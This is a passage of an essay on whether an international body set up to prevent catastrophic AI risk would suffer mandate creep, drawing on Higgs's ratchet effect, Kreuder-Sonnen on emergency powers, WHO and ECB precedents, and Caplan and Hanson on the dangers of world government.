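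Some philosophers deny that there is a principled line between catastrophic and lesser harms from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from AI. They argue that many researchers would accept this definition but in practice treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and concentrate on catastrophes from future systems. They call such distinctions arbitrary and want researchers and policymakers to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. Surveillance illustrates their point, since lists of AI's social harms include models that leak personal data, while a list of catastrophic risks that they cite includes surveillance by governments. The two cases differ in scale and in who is watching, but there is no obvious point at which one becomes the other.

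Despite this argument, a charter could still draw a line, just as the law sets a voting age even though children mature gradually. A treaty, unlike a research field, also needs a line to mark how much authority governments have agreed to give up. But without a natural boundary, anyone who later wanted the body to take up surveillance could fairly describe it as an extension of existing work.

Drafters could choose a much stricter term than the UN's founders did. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's threshold for "civilizational devastation": a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, so nobody could plausibly stretch the term to cover copyright.

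However, Bostrom's numbers set a minimum severity for the harm but no minimum probability. A body that prevents disasters has to act on probabilities, so an official could argue that almost any powerful model falls within its mandate because it slightly raises the risk of a billion deaths. A narrow charter would also have to limit which causes of harm count, as California's law does, and specify who estimates the likelihood.

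Governments might not agree on such a text. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that the American, Chinese and Russian governments would tend to agree that nuclear proliferation is harmful, whereas experts still dispute AI's long-term dangers. Nabil points to the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, which five countries voted against and eight abstained on even though it was not binding. Negotiators who disagree this much may settle for vague wording that everyone can accept.

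The same disagreement would make the vague phrase harder to exploit later, as long as governments interpret it. For example, Russia's veto kept the Security Council from adopting a resolution on climate change. But diverse membership is a much weaker safeguard when staff apply the term day to day, as IMF staff do with "macrocritical".

### Governing what comes before

A body that prevents AI disasters, rather than only punishing people after they happen, has to deal with training runs, chips and perhaps research, so its reach can grow while its purpose stays the same.

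The writer Robert Wright once defended this kind of reach. An international inspectorate against biological weapons might search someone's freezer for anthrax if evidence pointed to that person, and Wright thought it better to lose sovereignty over a freezer than over one's life. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan calls this "best-case thinking". He imagines a global environmental agency with enough power to succeed. Because environmental policy affects so much of the economy, the agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

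Prevention doesn't always reach so far. Few materials can fuel a nuclear bomb, so inspectors can track them and ignore most of the economy. After Iraq, though, they also had to ask about factories that make centrifuge parts. AI has fewer such bottlenecks. Nabil notes that data, algorithms and expertise are much easier to obtain than nuclear materials and knowledge. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent. Barnett and Scher say that frontier training currently takes many thousands of them, but warn that this could change. As training becomes more efficient, the body would also have to supervise smaller developers.

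A charter could limit this by listing the precursors that the body may regulate. The World Health Organization's listed functions restrained it in this way in the nuclear weapons case. But an AI body's list would go out of date as the technology changed, and the founders would then have to either lengthen the list or accept that the body would miss the danger.

This premise is the hardest of the four to answer, but it mainly predicts deepening. Inspectors would supervise more developers for the same purpose, which would give them no reason to regulate wages. Widening could follow indirectly, because inspectors who had to check hospital and university computers would learn how those institutions handled personal data, much as the fisheries inspectors learned how captains treated their crews.

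### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *Government Growth*, the economic historian Robert Higgs describes how emergencies enlarge national governments through a "ratchet effect", an argument he developed in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. A government expands sharply in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back. Some of its new powers survive in laws, court rulings and administrative decisions. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Crises also change opinions. Many Americans who had opposed big government in 1930 came to support it after fifteen years of depression and war.

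Higgs distinguishes a government's size from its scope (the number of matters it tries to influence) and its power to coerce. Scope and power correspond roughly to widening and deepening, and Higgs argues that growth in one eventually tends to bring growth in the other.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that crises matter so much to the growth of government. In a passage that Econlib (2014) quotes, he points to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. Caplan replied on the same page that Sweden had still experienced the crisis despite its neutrality. During the Second World War, government spending there jumped by 25 percentage points of national output, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that Sweden later returned to its long-run trend.

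The figures in Higgs's own article support Cowen on the main point. Swedish government spending rose from 16.5% of national output in 1937 to 31% in 1960, and nearly doubled to 60% by 1980 without a war or a depression. Higgs also names other causes, such as urbanization and the spread of voting rights. So an AI body might also grow in quiet times, and years without an emergency would be little assurance that its mandate was stable.

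International organizations have ratchets too. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen 2019) describes "authority leaps", in which a body suddenly and openly takes new powers and justifies them by necessity. Kreuder-Sonnen contrasts these with mission creep, which is slow and hard to notice, but both are mandate creep in the sense used here if nobody amends the charter.

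The WHO went beyond its formal powers during the SARS epidemic of 2003, which killed 774 people. Its rules did not let it publicize an outbreak without the affected state's approval, but it advised travellers to avoid parts of China and Canada and publicly rebuked China for its handling of the disease. In 2005 its members wrote similar emergency powers into the International Health Regulations.

The European Central Bank is evidence against relying on tight drafting. The EU's treaties gave it the narrow task of keeping prices stable and barred it from lending to governments. During the euro crisis it nevertheless became a lender of last resort to governments and demanded changes to their economic policies in return. Most eurozone governments, including Germany's, supported this, so a precise contract did not constrain the bank when the parties to it wanted something else.

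Kreuder-Sonnen gives several reasons why emergency powers tend to stay. Powerful states usually wanted them, or at least tolerated them, and can block their removal. Unanimity rules that make a charter hard to change also make a new power hard to abolish. Practice can reshape international law, so a precedent that most states accept begins to look lawful.

But governments have sometimes forced a retreat. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's essay for the website E-International Relations, compares two cases in which an institution's new powers were cut back with two in which they lasted. The Security Council kept its power to make laws for every state but had to add protections for people on its terrorist blacklist. The WHO kept the powers it had taken during SARS, but its handling of swine flu a few years later caused a backlash that led to several restrictions.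 The Council's permanent members mostly wanted to keep both of its new powers, so their influence can't explain why it retreated only on blacklisting.

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that opponents win when they can persuade others that a measure is out of proportion. This is easier when the sense of crisis has faded, when the measure has not clearly worked, or when it violates the rights of individuals and not only the sovereignty of states. By that reasoning, an AI body's emergency controls on data centres would be hard to reverse, because they would mostly burden companies and states, and because fear of AI may last longer than fear of an epidemic. Monitoring the whereabouts of former AI researchers, as MIRI's drafts allow, would be easier to reverse, because opponents could point to individuals whose rights it violated, as they did with Yassin Kadi.

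Great-power reluctance would probably restrain an AI body more than it restrained these organizations. Resolution 1373 placed no new burden on the United States, because it exported American counter-terrorism law to other countries, and Kreuder-Sonnen finds that people in smaller developing countries suffered the worst consequences. The United States and China have the leading AI developers, so new emergency powers over frontier AI would fall mainly on those two countries. They would have much less reason to resist powers that applied mostly to other countries' data centres.

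### Why governments bring new work

A body that could monitor the world's largest data centres would be useful for many other purposes, as its advocates already say. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that AI might escape human control should want the capacity to monitor and restrict AI, because that capacity would also help against terrorism, geopolitical destabilization and other disruption. This is a sensible way to win support for a treaty, but a government that joined because of terrorism would expect the body to do some work on terrorism.

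In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson describes a much older trend for particular functions of government to move from local to regional to national and then to global bodies. Kreuder-Sonnen also summarizes a theory that staff can drift from their task when the founding agreement is ambiguous and members lack the means or the unity to stop them. Diverse membership makes this drift harder to stop. Rivals such as the United States and China could easily block a formal expansion, but they might never agree to discipline a secretariat that was slowly expanding its own role.

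Evidence on many organizations gives some reason to doubt that narrow mandates tend to expand, since task-specific bodies added about one policy area each in 45 years. Members have also turned down chances to widen a mandate, as the OPCW's members did over counter-terrorism in 2001. Other institutions already deal with many of the subjects that an AI body might take on. Nabil wants UN agencies to handle AI within their own fields, which would leave governments less reason to give health or labour questions to data-centre inspectors.

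The most likely additions to the mandate are tasks that no other body could do. Governments might ask the inspectors to help enforce sanctions on chip exports, or to find out whose computers had run a cyberattack. Neither task is closely tied to preventing catastrophe, but both would need access and records that only the AI body had.

### Would growth do harm?

Caplan fears the most extreme outcome, a totalitarian world government that might last indefinitely. Totalitarian states lost the commitment of their own elites partly because those elites could see freer and richer countries abroad. Under a world government, they would have no such countries to see. Caplan thinks that problems too big for one country could gradually lead to such a government. An international environmental agency, for example, might eventually become a political union, as the European Economic Community became the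 European Union. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. The estimate rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that if it later decayed, no free countries would remain outside it to act as a "safety valve".

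This argument is a weaker objection to a narrow AI body than it first appears. Governments meant European integration to be open-ended, and they expanded it by signing new treaties. Caplan's own estimate of the risk, which he admits involves guesswork, falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease. Most of the danger would therefore come from states losing their independence, which a data-centre inspectorate would not cause unless much else changed.

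The dispute also depends on how dangerous AI is. Caplan concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. But in a post on Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, though the book also covered AI. Barnett and Scher think AI is on course to cause human extinction, so they accept far more international control. Even so, they rate the risk of a bad lock-in under their proposed halt as medium, which is the same as under light regulation but lower than under an American government race to build advanced AI.

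Hanson is more concerned about the loss of competition. Some systems decay over time, and global governance might make the whole world one of them. Hanson adds in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that a more competent form of government could be riskier, because it would displace more competition and could pursue harmful goals more effectively. A narrow body for frontier AI would stop countries from trying different safety rules and comparing the results.

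Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. An AI treaty would deliberately remove that option for AI developers, since it would fail if they could move to a country with looser rules. The loss would matter far more if the body began to regulate what ordinary people could say or do with AI.

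In the 2018 post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson says it may be very hard to weigh unlikely extreme scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less, and worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly. Others put more weight on the danger of too little governance. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) answers warnings about government by pointing out that anarchy has risks too. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, argues that a world system able to settle disputes and reduce security competition would significantly lower the risk of extinction. Someone who accepts that view might welcome an AI body that grew into a broader role.

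A mandate that never changed could also fail. *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin 2025) summarizes the former White House staffer's concern that early rules might lock governments into the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power. Ball also worries that the rules might rely on the wrong tool, such as computing thresholds for models when regulating companies would be better. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem before 1991, when they kept to their narrow task and missed Iraq's secret programme.

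Ball concludes that governments should not regulate AI yet. They could instead found a narrow body and openly amend its charter as they learned more, which would let it adapt without mandate creep. But an easy amendment procedure would help members who wanted to widen the mandate as much as those who wanted to update it.

### Is a minimal mandate coherent?

Some critics think the purpose of a minimal mandate also justifies a broader one. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to Habermas's plan to keep the world organization out of economic policy. In *Alternative Visions of a New Global Order* (2008), she argues that there is no morally significant difference between massive human rights violations in armed conflict and those caused by the rules of the global economy. An organization that exists to protect human rights would then have no good reason to ignore the economic violations.

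The same objection applies to an AI body that exists because AI might kill millions of people. Its mandate would cover an engineered virus but not mass unemployment that spread hunger through several poor countries, even if the unemployment killed as many people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would presumably call that distinction arbitrary too.

Habermas's view that a narrow mandate rests on near-universal agreement offers a partial answer. Governments that agree on little else might agree to stop anyone from using AI to build a biological weapon, but they would not agree on how to share the losses from automation. On this view, the mandate is narrow because of limits on what states will accept and inspectors can verify, not because other deaths matter less.

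This answer would not satisfy people who suffer harms the treaty leaves out, and they could quote the treaty's own reasons to press for a wider mandate. A preamble about protecting humanity from AI would help them, and could also help lawyers claim implied powers for the body. A charter that described only the job, such as verifying that nobody exceeds agreed limits on training, would leave both groups with weaker arguments.
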